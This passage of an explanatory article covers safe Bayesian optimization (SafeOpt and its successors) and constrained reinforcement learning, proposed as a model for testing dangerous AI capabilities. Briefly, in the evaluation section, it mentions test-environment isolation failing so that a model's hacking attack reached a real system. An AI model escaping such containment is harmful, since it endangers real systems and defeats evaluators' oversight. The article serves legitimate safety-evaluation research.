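# Safe Bayesian optimization and safe exploration as models for testing dangerous AI capabilities

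## What does it mean to explore an unknown function safely?

Safe exploration is the study of how to learn by experiment when some experiments would do harm. Much of the work on it belongs to Bayesian optimization, a family of machine learning methods for finding good settings of a system when each trial is slow or expensive. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) motivates the problem with a medical case. Physicians can aid the rehabilitation of people with spinal cord injuries by stimulating the cord through an implanted array of electrodes. The array allows many stimulation patterns, and nobody knows what a new pattern will do until someone tries it. Bad patterns are often painful and set the rehabilitation back, so a physician cannot try them all.

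Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so one cautious approach is to begin near the patterns that patients are known to tolerate and move outwards as results come in. Sui and colleagues used data from rats with spinal injuries, not human patients. The data consisted of the muscle activity triggered by each of 351 stimulations, which used 126 different electrode configurations.

### The formal problem

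Let x be one setting, such as one electrode configuration. An unknown function f gives each setting a true value f(x). A query is an experiment at one setting, and it returns a measurement y = f(x) + noise. The task is to find a setting with a high value of f while keeping f(x) at or above a safety limit h at every query, including the first.

The safety limit h applies to a setting's true value, not to its measured value. If h is 1, querying a setting whose true value is 0.95 is a violation even if the reading is 1.05, while a reading of 0.95 is not a violation if the true value is 1.05.

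The original formulation uses one function, muscle response, as both the quantity to maximize and the quantity that must stay above the limit. Later versions use one or more separate functions for safety, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. This separation matters when the quantity experimenters want to learn about differs from the one that can hurt someone. A setting's margin is the distance between the safety quantity at that setting and the limit h.

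### Whether violations count while learning

Ordinary Bayesian optimization has no safety limit. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, scores every untried setting by how promising or informative it looks, tests the one with the highest score, and repeats. Sui and colleagues ran a standard algorithm of this type, GP-UCB, on a database of film ratings, with the average rating as the safety limit. For one user, GP-UCB started from a film the user had rated 5 out of 5, and its fourth recommendation fell below the limit.

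Constrained Bayesian optimization applies its limit only to the final answer. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuning a controller to use as little energy as possible. Without a cap on tracking error, the best solution would be to set every control gain to zero, so that the machine does nothing. An engineer therefore adds the cap, lets the search exceed it along the way, and requires only that the final controller stay within it. Some methods fall between this approach and the strict one by allowing a fixed number of failures.

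Safe Bayesian optimization is the strict version, in which every query must respect the limit, however good the final answer turns out to be. Which version fits depends on how much damage a violation does. Fiedler and colleagues compare two robots. For the first, a crash only spoils one experimental run, so a few crashes are acceptable, and an algorithm that tolerates them can explore more aggressively and end up with better behaviour. For the second, a crash may destroy the robot, so the strict version is appropriate even though learning is slower.

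### Predicting the value of an untried setting

To stay within the limit at an untried setting, an algorithm needs a prediction and a reliable estimate of how wrong that prediction might be. The usual tool starts with a kernel, a function that takes two settings and returns how strongly their values are expected to be related. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of similarity. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/γ²), where d is the distance between the settings and γ sets the scale. With γ = 1, the kernel is 1 for identical settings, 0.78 for settings half a unit apart and 0.02 for settings two units apart.

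A Gaussian process is a probability model over whole functions. The function's values at any finite set of settings are jointly normally distributed, with covariances given by a kernel k. Suppose that before any data the model predicts 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1, and that one query at setting 0 then returns 2.0, with noise whose standard deviation is 0.1. The updated prediction at any setting x is 2.0 × k(x, 0)/1.01, and the updated variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01, where 1.01 is the prior variance plus the noise variance. Near the query, the prediction is close to 2 and the uncertainty is small. Further away, the prediction returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

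A confidence interval turns these two numbers into a range, the prediction plus or minus β standard deviations. An algorithm certifies a setting as safe only if the bottom of the range is at least h. The table uses h = 1 and, for easy arithmetic, β = 2.

| Setting | Kernel value with setting 0 | Prediction | Standard deviation | Interval | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 to 2.18 | yes |
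| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.90 | 0.29 | 1.32 to 2.49 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.54 | 0.63 | 0.28 to 2.81 | no |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −1.96 to 2.04 | no |

The row for setting 0.5 shows how safe optimization differs from ordinary optimization. The best guess there is comfortably above the limit, but a safe algorithm still does not test that setting, because values well below the limit remain plausible.

However, a multiplier of 2 does not guarantee safety. A safety proof needs intervals that contain the true function at all settings and in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. The Gaussian process's standard deviation describes the uncertainty at only one setting at a time. Covering all settings and rounds together requires a larger β, and how much larger depends on how complicated f is allowed to be.

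### Two ways to limit how wild the function can be

The simpler limit is a Lipschitz constant, L, which is an upper bound on how much f can change per unit of distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). Suppose the interval at setting 0 is correct, so that f(0) is at least 1.78, and let L be 2. Then f(0.3) is at least 1.78 − 0.6 = 1.18, which is safe, and the bound guarantees safety up to a distance of 0.39. If the true constant is 4, f(0.3) could be as low as 0.58, but an algorithm using L = 2 would still certify that setting as safe.

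The other limit is the RKHS norm, which measures a function's complexity relative to a kernel. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) contains all functions that can be built by adding weighted copies of the kernel, centred at different settings, and the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights aᵢ and centres xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) states the standard assumption of safe optimization in terms of a safety function that is a weighted sum of kernels and has a norm of at most B, a known number.

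For example, one copy of the kernel from the table, centred at 0 with weight 2, is a smooth hill that falls from 2 at setting 0 to 1.56 at setting 0.5. Its norm is 2. Two copies, centred at 0 and 0.5 with weights of about 5.08 and −3.96, give a steeper curve that falls from 2 to 0 between the same settings, and the norm rises to 3.19. The norm also limits the function's height. If k(x, x) is at most 1, no value of the function can exceed its norm in size, as *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) notes.

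The confidence interval depends directly on the norm, because β in the formulas that Fiedler and colleagues review is the norm plus a term for the noise and the data collected so far. For the single query above, with δ = 0.05 and a norm of 2, one of these formulas gives a β of about 5.3. Setting 0.2 then loses its certificate because the bottom of its interval drops to 0.36. Setting 0.1 narrowly keeps its certificate, with the bottom of its interval at 1.06, but would lose it with a norm of 3.19.

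The true norm is unknown, so the user supplies an upper bound. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly cautious, while too low a bound may lead to unsafe exploration. Choosing a large enough bound is harder to justify than assuming the norm is finite. On a finite set of settings with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm, so that assumption rules out no functions.

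### Why data alone cannot certify a new setting

More data cannot replace such assumptions. If a thousand queries at different settings each returned about 2, the function could still equal −50 at the one setting left untried. More queries at the thousand settings would not rule this out, and a query at the last setting is the experiment whose safety is in doubt. Sui and colleagues call the task without any assumptions "hopeless". Some link between the values at different settings has to come from outside the data, and the Lipschitz constant and the norm bound are two ways to supply it.

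Even with a correct link, the user must provide a seed set of settings known to be safe in advance, such as stimulation patterns that patients already tolerate. Before the first query there are no results to extend, so without a seed set the first experiment could be unsafe. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed, takes the seed set, the kernel, L and h as inputs.

These inputs are hard to check by experiment. Fiedler and colleagues observe that any queries used to estimate L would already have to be safe. The knowledge that makes the experiments safe therefore has to come from physics, simulation, earlier cases or expert judgement.

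### Tests of dangerous capabilities

AI safety research took up safe exploration early, though for a different purpose. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it as one of five research problems about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their account, the AI system itself explores by trying actions to learn what they do, and some of those actions are disastrous. Their fictional office-cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that engineers can hard-code the avoidance of a few known catastrophes, such as by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid.

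When people test an AI model, the model becomes the unknown function and the evaluators choose the experiments. Applying safe exploration here is an analogy, because Sui and colleagues had medicine, recommender systems and robot control in mind.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers combine such tests. The least demanding approach is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. A threat simulation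 imitates an attack most closely. Novices might attempt simulations of the attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare success rates.

Many developers have published safety policies that use the results. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A capability threshold describes what the model can do, so it differs from a safety limit in the sense of h, which would describe how much harm a test may cause. Well-contained tests of a model far above the threshold may cause no harm, while a careless test of a weaker model may cause some.

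The difficult cases are near-threshold models, for which the available evidence cannot show whether they are at a capability threshold or just below it. A comparison with older models is usually enough to clear a model well behind the frontier. When it is not enough, the Frontier Model Forum's scheme moves on to bottleneck assessments and then, if no bottleneck remains, to threat simulations. The most realistic tests therefore tend to be run on the models most likely to be dangerous.

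Realism can also make a test harmful. An evaluation of hacking skill requires the model to attack something, and only the isolation of the test environment keeps the attack harmless. If the isolation fails, as it did in several evaluations in 2026, the attack reaches a real system. A realistic weapons simulation could leave its participants with new knowledge, or with written instructions that someone could steal. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks designers of threat simulations to balance representative conditions against safeguards. But a developer that skips the test would not know whether the model needs stronger protection. The physician with the electrode array faces the same dilemma, which safe exploration can address under certain conditions. The function must be regular enough to extrapolate, someone must be able to state the limit and name a safe starting point, and violations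 must be visible when they occur. An occasional error must also be survivable, because the guarantees hold only with high probability. How much of the method carries over to a near-threshold AI model depends on whether these conditions can hold there.

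## How does SafeOpt enlarge a set of safe experiments?

SafeOpt repeatedly works out which settings the results so far prove to be safe, queries one of them and updates its predictions. A good result near the edge of this safe set can prove that settings beyond it are also safe, so the set can grow without any query outside it. The 2015 version by Sui and colleagues assumes a finite list of settings and a single function f for both performance and safety.

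### One round of the algorithm

SafeOpt begins each round with a confidence interval for every setting, where the multiplier of the standard deviation is √β, not β, in this paper's notation. It keeps only the part of the new interval that overlaps with all earlier intervals for the same setting. If one round gives 1.2 to 2.8 and the next gives 1.0 to 2.3, it keeps 1.2 to 2.3. The ends of this overlap are the lower bound ℓ(x) and the upper bound u(x). Because the lower bound never falls, a setting certified as safe stays certified. However, if a single interval misses the true value, every later overlap misses it too.

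Next, the algorithm updates the safe set. A setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In words, the lowest plausible value at x, minus the largest drop that L allows between x and x′, must be at or above the limit.

Two subsets of the safe set are worth querying. Potential expanders are certified settings that might enlarge the set. A certified setting x qualifies if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′, so that a result at the top of x's interval would certify x′. Potential maximizers are certified settings that might be the best. Their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set, and any certified setting that fails this test must be worse than another one.

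SafeOpt then queries the potential expander or potential maximizer with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x). It skips settings that lie well inside the safe set and have mediocre values, because learning more about them would neither enlarge the safe set nor change which setting it picks as best.

Sui and colleagues also describe a variant of the update that admits x′ if its own lower bound is at least h, regardless of its distance from other settings. This variant enlarges the safe set more readily and depends less on L. Setting L to infinity removes the distance rule, so the algorithm certifies settings using only the Gaussian process. Most later experiments use the algorithm this way.

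### How far the safe set can grow

Noisy measurements never reveal f(x) exactly, so the analysis supposes that the algorithm can learn it to within a tolerance ε. The one-step reachability operator then describes what a set S of safe settings can certify:

R_ε(S) = S together with every x for which some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Applying the operator to the seed set S₀ gives the settings that the algorithm can certify as safe by querying the seeds. Applying the operator again gives the settings that the algorithm can certify by querying the enlarged set, and so on until the set stops growing. The final set, R̄_ε(S₀), is the reachable safe set. It depends on the true function, so nobody knows it in advance, but it is a fair target for the algorithm.

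Suppose the settings are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, with h = 0, L = 1 and ε = 0.4, and the only seed is setting 0. The table shows the true values and the worst-case lower bounds, which each end up 0.4 below the true value.

| Setting | True value | Lower bound | Farthest setting it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4 |
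| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | none beyond itself |
| 6 | 0.4 | never queried | – |
| 7 | −0.3 | never queried | – |

SafeOpt starts with only a lower bound of 0 on the value at the seed, setting 0. That bound certifies no neighbours, so the first query has to be at setting 0. Once the lower bound there reaches 2.6, settings 1 and 2 join the safe set. Queries at setting 2 raise its lower bound to 2.0 and bring in settings 3 and 4. Setting 4 brings in setting 5. The growth ends there because certifying setting 6 would require a lower bound of at least 1 at setting 5, and the bound is 0.6.

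Setting 6 is safe, with a margin of 0.4, but SafeOpt never certifies it. More queries at setting 5 would not help, because certifying setting 6 would require a lower bound at setting 5 equal to the true value of 1.0. A smaller Lipschitz constant would help only with more precise measurements. The steepest drop in the table is 0.7, between settings 6 and 7, so L can be no smaller than 0.7. With L = 0.7, setting 5 would need a lower bound of at least 0.7, which requires a tolerance of 0.3 or less.

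A finer grid brings the edge of the safe set closer to the limit. If the values followed straight lines between the whole numbers and the settings were 0.1 apart, the original L and ε would extend the safe set to 5.9. But no grid removes the gap entirely. The Lipschitz condition makes f(x) at least f(x′) − L · d(x, x′), so any setting the operator adds has a true value of at least h + ε. The method therefore has no guarantee for settings whose margin is smaller than the tolerance.

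A second limitation is that SafeOpt cannot reach safe settings beyond an unsafe gap, however precise its measurements are. If the example also included settings 8, 9 and 10, and the value recovered to 2.5 at setting 10, that setting would be safer than setting 4, but the unsafe setting 7 would separate it from the seed. Certifying setting 10 from setting 5 would take a lower bound of 5. No amount of data could supply one, because a lower bound that high would also prove setting 7 safe. The same problem arises at any unsafe gap, because a certificate based on distance also covers every nearer setting. If the best setting lies beyond the gap, SafeOpt will return the best one on the seed's side.

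### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with the best value in the reachable safe set, f*_ε, and not with the best value anywhere. Their main theorem assumes that:

- f has Lipschitz constant L, and its squared RKHS norm is at most B
- the noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size is bounded
- the seed set is not empty, and every setting in it is truly safe
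- the confidence intervals use β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of the round and γ is the largest amount of information that t queries could give about f.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every query then has a true value of at least h, and from some round t* onwards, the certified setting with the highest lower bound has a true value of at least f*_ε − ε. The failure probability δ applies to the whole run, however long it lasts, rather than to each query separately.

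The round t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (βγ) ≥ C · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where C depends only on the noise and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large. The number of queries grows slightly more than fourfold, because β and γ also rise slowly with t. This is the usual price of averaging out noise, since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements.

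The bound shows how the required number of queries scales, but it is far too large to use for planning. In the example with eight settings, seven would be reachable with perfect measurements. For that example, the formula gives more than a billion queries if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the Gaussian process's prior has a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 0.05. The experiments in the same paper used between 100 and 300 queries.

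The choice of β ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value in every round. When this holds, every point in the safe set is safe. The seeds are safe by assumption. If x′ joins the safe set because of x, the entry rule gives ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. The interval at x is correct, so f(x) ≥ ℓ(x), and the Lipschitz condition gives f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′). Therefore f(x′) ≥ h, and the same argument applies to each later addition.

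The algorithm also makes progress. While the safe set stays the same, upper bounds fall and lower bounds rise, so the potential expanders and maximizers can only become fewer. The algorithm keeps querying the most uncertain setting in this shrinking group, so after enough queries every interval in the group is narrower than ε. If the reachable safe set still contained an uncertified setting, some certified setting could certify a new one once its own value was known to within ε. But that certified setting is a potential expander, so its value is already known that precisely and the new setting must have been certified. Hence either the safe set grows or it already covers the reachable safe set. It can grow only as many times as there are settings to add, so their number appears in the bound. Once the intervals of all potential maximizers are narrower than ε, the one with the highest lower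 bound has a value within ε of the reachable optimum.

In the example, setting 5 always remains a potential expander because its upper bound can never drop below its true value of 1.0. The user therefore has to add a stopping rule that ends the run when no potential expander or maximizer has an interval wider than the tolerance ε.

### The first experiments

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions that matched their assumptions perfectly. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process over a 50-by-50 grid of settings, tried 100 random safe seeds for each function, and ran 100 queries from each seed. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores the limit, and with their own variant, Safe-UCB, which picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely queried a setting below the limit, while GP-UCB did so a number of times. SafeOpt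 also found better settings than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes ignored low-valued settings at the edge of the safe set and never discovered the better region beyond them. SafeOpt queries such settings because they are potential expanders.

The film test used about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated, so every recommendation could be scored with a real rating. Over 300 recommendations, GP-UCB broke the limit much sooner than the two safe algorithms. For one user, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation fell below the limit, while SafeOpt's first four, *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all scored above it. The safe algorithms still made an occasional unsafe recommendation. Film ratings do not come from a Gaussian process, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately.

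In the spinal stimulation test, each setting consisted of four numbers giving the positions of the two active electrodes. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable safe set, while GP-UCB soon chose settings that produced too weak a response. This is weaker evidence than a live trial would give, because the researchers fitted the kernel to recorded stimulations, so the algorithm started with information that might not be available before a new patient's first stimulation.

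Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) first used SafeOpt on a physical robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuning the controller of a small commercial four-rotor drone. A setting was a pair of controller gains, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to errors in its position and speed. The 10,000 candidate pairs deliberately included some certain to cause a crash. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The seed was a stable but sluggish controller, and no later controller was allowed to perform much worse than that.

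After 30 experiments, the drone had a fast and smooth controller and had tried no unsafe pairs of gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the pair that had the most uncertain prediction, which makes the drone unstable. The result does not directly test the theorem, because the researchers dropped the Lipschitz constant to avoid tuning another number and fixed the intervals at two standard deviations on either side.

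Their setup also shows why a seed must perform better than the safety limit. If the limit had equalled the seed's performance, the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring controller, and the search could not have moved beyond the seed.

### Separating safety from performance

A performance score can be a poor measure of safety. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) scored a second drone controller by how closely the drone followed its target position, and placed the safety limit on that score alone. The algorithm certified more and more aggressive controllers as safe, since these reach the target quickly. Aggressive controllers also amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash even though the algorithm had respected the limit.

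SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints") gives each safety requirement its own function. A setting joins the safe set only if it passes the entry rule for every safety function. It counts as a potential expander if measuring it might show that a new setting is safe under at least one of them. Each query measures performance and all the safety quantities at once, and the algorithm picks the setting with the widest confidence interval for any of these quantities. The guarantee has the same form as before, but safety now means that no requirement is broken.

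The drone also had to never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second, because rapid rotation is a sign of dangerous oscillation. The algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before any violation. It found a controller somewhat faster than the seed but with more damping to keep the rotation moderate.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also showed how to apply results from one situation to another. They treated the drone's flying speed as a context, a condition that the algorithm accounts for but does not choose. A kernel over contexts encodes how similar the results at two speeds should be. Starting from data gathered at 1 metre per second on a circular course, they raised the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second without a violation. The best controller changed as the speed rose, because the aggressive gains that worked well at low speed became unsafe at high speed. The guarantee requires at least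 one certified setting in every new context. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and an expert has to be consulted.

The same paper proves that SafeOpt-MC remains safe without a Lipschitz constant if it certifies settings from the Gaussian process's intervals alone and those intervals are correct. However, it then becomes hard to prove that the algorithm will eventually explore every setting within reach.

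Another way to avoid assuming a separate Lipschitz constant is to derive one from the norm bound. If a function's RKHS norm is at most B, its values at x and x′ differ by at most B times the kernel distance between them, √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)). With the squared-exponential kernel and γ = 1, settings half a unit apart have a kernel distance of 0.67, so a function with a norm of 2 can change by at most 1.33 between them. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the norm bound this way, so the user has to justify one number instead of two.

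SafeOpt's three main sets, the safe set, the expanders and the maximizers, have changed little since 2015. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) keeps all three but replaces the Gaussian process's intervals with a different kind of bound. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on SafeOpt-MC and uses a communications network as an example, where expanding the safe set means trying settings that may give poorer coverage.

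### Spending fewer queries on the edge

SafeOpt both expands the safe set and searches it for the best setting, and it chooses between these tasks by which has the widest interval. This works badly when safety and performance have different scales. If performance varies by hundreds of units and the safety quantity by less than one, the widest interval will nearly always be for performance, and the safe set will hardly grow.

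*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes StageOpt, which expands the safe set and optimizes within it in separate stages. The algorithm first queries only potential expanders until the safe set stops growing, then runs an ordinary optimizer, such as GP-UCB, within that set. Experimenters can therefore measure different things in each stage. In a clinical trial, they could first ask only whether a stimulus is comfortable and later measure how well it works.

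StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's in simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of settings, with safety values a tenth as large as the performance values. StageOpt also found good settings sooner. In the simplest simulation, the two methods did about equally well.

The researchers then used StageOpt with a patient whose arms and legs were paralysed. Over ten weeks, they ran 564 trials of spinal stimulation through a 32-electrode implant to improve the patient's grip. The algorithm chose which electrodes to activate, and a search over a narrow range set the frequency and strength of the current. According to the paper, no stimulation pattern was unsafe, and after about 400 trials the algorithm's patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had found. This is stronger evidence than the rat data because the experiments were live and a mistake would have hurt someone. But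 there was only one patient, and the claim that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region depends on the physicians' judgement. The method also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, although the aim of rehabilitation is to change it.

StageOpt still maps the whole reachable safe set, including parts that don't affect the final choice. Suppose, in the worked example, that performance is a separate function and setting 1 is already known to be best. SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt would both still query settings 4 and 5, which are close to the limit, to expand the safe set.

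GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, avoids testing such settings. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) designed it as an add-on to any ordinary optimizer, which may be unsafe on its own. The optimizer proposes a setting, and GoOSE allows the query if that setting is in the safe set. Otherwise, GoOSE queries settings already certified as safe that could reveal whether the proposed one is safe, until it can certify the proposal or rule it out.

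GoOSE keeps two versions of the safe set. The pessimistic set uses lower bounds and contains the settings that GoOSE may query now. The optimistic set uses upper bounds and contains every setting that might still be certified as safe. The optimizer may propose anything in the optimistic set, so it does not waste proposals on settings that can never be certified.

In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many safety queries as a method that explores everything, but it usually needs fewer. In simulated optimization problems, it approached the best reachable value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two-dimensional settings, where the safe set has a longer edge and more of it is irrelevant. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a Mars rover that had to find a route to a destination without crossing slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Across 64 scenarios built from real terrain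 data, GoOSE found its first route with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier algorithm that explored without a destination. Another method that also aimed at the destination needed 38%, though its rover traveled much less while exploring. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends pessimistic and optimistic sets to environments where the same action can have different outcomes.

SafeOpt's test for a potential expander uses only the best-case result, however improbable. An information-theoretic rule for choosing among certified settings also uses the probability that a result will change the verdict on an uncertified setting. It measures uncertainty about that verdict in bits, so a setting with a 50% chance of being safe carries 1 bit and one with a 99% chance carries only 0.08 bits. The expected reduction in this uncertainty from testing a certified setting is called mutual information,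 and the rule picks the setting where it is highest. Turchetta and colleagues suggest mutual information as one way for GoOSE to decide which settings would be most informative about a proposal. The choice of rule affects only the speed of learning, because safety comes from querying only certified settings.

### Reaching a region cut off from the seed set

None of these changes helps SafeOpt reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap. GoSafe, which Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) developed for robots, can reach such a region because it drops the rule that every experiment must be certified safe in advance. SafeOpt treats an experiment as a single step in which the user chooses a setting and the result is either safe or not. But a robot's movement unfolds over time, and there are usually warning signs before a fall or collision. A computer that monitors the robot's position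 and speed can therefore interrupt the experiment and switch to a backup controller before any harm occurs.

The backup must work from whatever state the robot is in when it takes over, so GoSafe has to learn which states each controller can recover from. It begins by running SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. When this yields nothing new, it tries certified combinations of controllers and other starting positions to map the states from which a safe recovery is possible. It then tries controllers from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones. If the robot is about to leave the mapped states, the backup takes over. If the run finishes without interruption, GoSafe has found a new safe region and explores it in the same way as the original one.

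The order matters because, if the map were small, the backup would cut short nearly every trial of a distant controller. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the robot's dynamics, GoSafe finds the best safe controller overall and avoids failures with high probability. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven rotating arm.

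In the example with settings 0 to 10, GoSafe could try setting 10 directly and, if the run went well, never need to go near setting 7. But GoSafe also requires that harm build up gradually, that the warning signs be measurable, and that the backup act in time. If the damage happens as soon as the experiment starts, the backup can't prevent it, and the search is again confined to the region around the seed.

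## How do constrained decision processes and shields keep a learning agent safe?

SafeOpt assumes that an experimenter can query any certified setting in any round, and that one experiment does not affect the next. An agent that moves through the world has less freedom, because each action changes the state from which it takes the next one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car heading towards a cliff. The car is unharmed until it goes over the edge, but once it is too close to stop, no action can save it. A rule that checks only whether the present state is harmful would let the car get that close.

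The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without knowing some or all of the probabilities and rewards, and learns a good policy by trial and error.

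### A budget for expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each action in each state, and a budget τ. For an episode of T steps, the task is to find the policy that solves

maximize E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)] subject to E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ τ,

where r is the reward, c is the cost, and E is the average over everything that chance might do while the agent follows the policy. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget. The model suits any controller with competing objectives. Routledge, which publishes Eitan Altman's book on CMDPs, mentions low delays, low losses and high throughput as examples.

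The Lagrangian form of the problem replaces the budget with a price. For a multiplier λ of at least 0, it scores each policy by

expected reward + λ · (τ − expected cost).

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route with a reward of 6 and no cost, or a fast route with a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.5. The budget for expected cost is 0.2. Each route's score is its reward minus λ times the difference between its expected cost and the budget, where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 8, both routes score 7.6. The fast route scores higher when λ is lower, and the slow route scores higher when λ is higher. The best policy within the budget takes the fast route 40% of the time, which uses up the budget and earns an average reward of 7.6, the same optimal value as the penalized problem at λ = 8. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that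 the constrained and penalized problems have the same optimal value under certain conditions.

The agent does not know the right value of λ in advance. A typical Lagrangian algorithm raises λ when costs exceed the budget and lowers it when they fall below, so the agent can exceed the budget while λ is still too low. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, several earlier algorithms with proven guarantees let the total excess cost grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes could bring ten times as much excess cost.

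### What an average can hide

Under an expected-cost budget, a rare disaster can count the same as a small, regular harm. A harm of 100 with a probability of 0.0001 has an expected cost of 0.01, the same as a certain harm of 0.01. An agent that takes this risk once per episode has a 63% chance of causing the large harm at least once in 10,000 episodes, even if it never exceeds its budget. The delivery robot's policy also stays within its budget only on average, since on 40% of its trips the robot takes a route whose expected cost is two and a half times the budget.

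One alternative is to limit the probability of harm. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) does this with a barrier function, which gives each state a danger score. Suppose the score is at most 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.0004 per step on average. After 100 steps, the expected score is at most 0.05, and the probability of having reached an unsafe state is at most 5%. The algorithm learns the barrier function during exploration and replaces actions that would break the function's conditions. The bound is weakest at the beginning and improves as the agent collects data.

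An ordinary CMDP can limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first reaches one and the episode ends there, because the expected cost then equals that probability. This works only if every unsafe state counts as equally bad. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a limit on total or average cost cannot express a limit on this probability, but that depends on how the designer sets up the costs.

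A per-step constraint is stricter because it applies to every state the agent visits, so the agent cannot make up for one bad state with many good ones. SafeOpt similarly applies the safety limit h to every query.

### Staying within the budget from the first episode

In research on CMDPs, "zero constraint violation" usually means that the policy's expected cost is within the budget in every episode, including the first. An individual episode can still go badly. For example, a policy with a 0.0001 chance of causing a harm of 100 satisfies this condition if the budget is at least 0.01.

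Liu and colleagues achieve zero violation in this sense with the algorithm OptPess-LP. It needs a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget by some amount, called the slack. After each episode, the algorithm updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, then adds a margin for uncertainty to every reward and cost. Among the policies that stay within the budget even with the raised costs, it picks the one with the highest raised reward. The raised costs rule out policies that might exceed the budget, while the raised rewards lead it to try unfamiliar actions.

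At first, the margins may be so large that no policy qualifies. The algorithm therefore repeats the known safe policy until that policy's estimated cost plus its margin falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses then has an expected cost within the budget.

This guarantee depends on several conditions:

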